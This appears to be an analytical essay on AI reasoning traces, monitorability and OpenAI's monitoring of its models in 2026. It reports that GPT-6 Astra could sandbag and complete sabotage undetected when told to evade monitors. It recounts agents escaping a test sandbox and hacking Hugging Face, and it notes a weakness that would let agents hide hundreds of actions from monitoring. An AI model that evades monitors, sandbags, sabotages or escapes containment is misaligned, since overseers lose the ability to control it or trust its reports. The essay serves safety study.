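Hiding traces from users makes it easier for a developer to leave them untrained, because complaints and ratings from users who read raw traces would give the developer a reason to make them more pleasant to read, which might make them less candid. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users a summary instead of the raw trace since its first reasoning model, according to its *o1 system card*. It also wants to protect the reasoning from copying, and its index of safety posts, *Research and releases*, mentions a campaign to extract protected model reasoning. Traces are valuable training data, as the many models distilled from R1 show, so safety is unlikely to be the only reason for hiding them.

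One side wants to remove dangerous instructions from traces, and the other wants to keep signs of bad intent, such as a plan to cheat on a test. These are partly different text, so a trace could in principle leave out the instructions and still reveal the plan. But a model rewarded for omitting a poison's dose might stop working out the dose, or might work it out without writing it down. If it learned to do the second, it might also stop writing down plans to cheat.

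The finding about "bad thoughts" is a good reason for caution, but it concerns penalties for signs of misbehaviour and may not apply to penalties for dangerous detail. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, only one of them with a penalty for dangerous detail in its traces, and giving both tasks where cheating raises the score. If a monitor reading the traces caught a smaller share of the cheating by the model trained with the penalty, the penalty would have made that model's traces less informative.

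Until someone runs such a test, leaving traces untrained seems the better choice for hosted models, because developers can keep harmful text from users by showing them a summary instead. The choice is harder for open-weight models, because unfiltered traces expose readers to harmful text, but training the traces may remove a useful warning for whoever runs the model. OpenAI chose unfiltered traces for gpt-oss. Anthropic also withholds the raw traces of its hosted models, but that doesn't show whether it scores them in training.

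### Less informative traces in GPT-6 Astra

Traces can become less useful to monitors even if no grader ever reads them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

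Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. These results come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, so they measure what it can do rather than how often it does so unprompted.

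OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, if the flagging system relied on traces, a model that wrote down less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved the same. A similar problem affects OpenAI's measure of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to emphasise that the measure counts only metagaming that the model puts into words in its trace.

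A later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra linked the decline in monitorability to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to greater ability, Inc. Russia reported. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a relatively small model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a developer could gain safety without losing accuracy by paying higher running costs. The later study also gives a reason not to overstate the danger, since in some tests the models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors.

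Outside experts also worry about model architecture. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing the next piece of text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. A rule against scoring traces would not prevent architectural changes from making reasoning unreadable.

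On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed an industry-wide limit on AI development. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before they build more powerful systems.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the most specific published figure for the compute that monitoring requires. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce text) being monitored, though the share varies a good deal between training and evaluation workloads. This figure may not apply to Astra's public release, for which the safety overview mentions only a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all use with tools.

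The system works in stages to limit this cost. Classifiers check every token by reading the model's internal activity, much like the probes Kakkar and colleagues tested. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the available reasoning, tool use and the whole sequence of events. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

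These investigators look for actions such as data theft and unauthorised access, and they work too slowly to keep harmful text from a reader. A model writing 100 tokens a second would produce 180,000 tokens in half an hour. The streaming guards in the runtime tests had to react within a few sentences. The 20 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the overhead of filtering traces as users read them.

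OpenAI tested the system by replaying a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the hack. This is weaker evidence than catching a new incident, because OpenAI expanded the system after the July one. But in September the system flagged a real breach of OpenAI's internet restrictions within 15 minutes.

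Safeguards have also delayed training and releases. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's requirements slow model releases. Much of that delay comes from isolating training systems from the internet, so trace monitoring alone doesn't explain it.

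Outsiders have checked little of this. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes and published only a broad summary. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a four-month project that should bear more directly on traces. Another organisation, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to withhold confidential information, but not to withhold a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

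### Refusals and missing accuracy figures

OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, the improvement isn't just the result of a different refusal threshold. But OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards used in its products, so the results don't count harmless requests that a classifier would wrongly block. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter threshold to users flagged as potentially high-risk, so an average refusal rate won't describe every user's experience.

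Encouragingly, the system card reports that resistance to malicious instructions in outside material, such as a web page that an agent reads, rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. OpenAI trains against such attacks with an automated attacker and says that the method preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. The attacks do not include poisoned training data or, as far as the description shows, bogus reasoning steps like those that Xue and colleagues planted.

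None of these results isolates the effect of one safeguard. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the training data, grading, robustness training and monitoring, and Astra is also a more capable model. If safety training lowered Astra's reasoning scores, other improvements could have raised them by more. OpenAI also warns against comparing safety scores across system cards, because its tests and graders change over time.

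Neither the August post nor the safety overview gives a model's accuracy before and after a single safeguard, and no such figures seem to be public for any deployed model. OpenAI could probably make a rough estimate of the safety tax from models it already has, by comparing a released model's reasoning scores with those of its "helpful-only" version. The gpt-oss card says OpenAI trains helpful-only versions of its models to comply with unsafe prompts. This extra training could itself raise or lower the scores.
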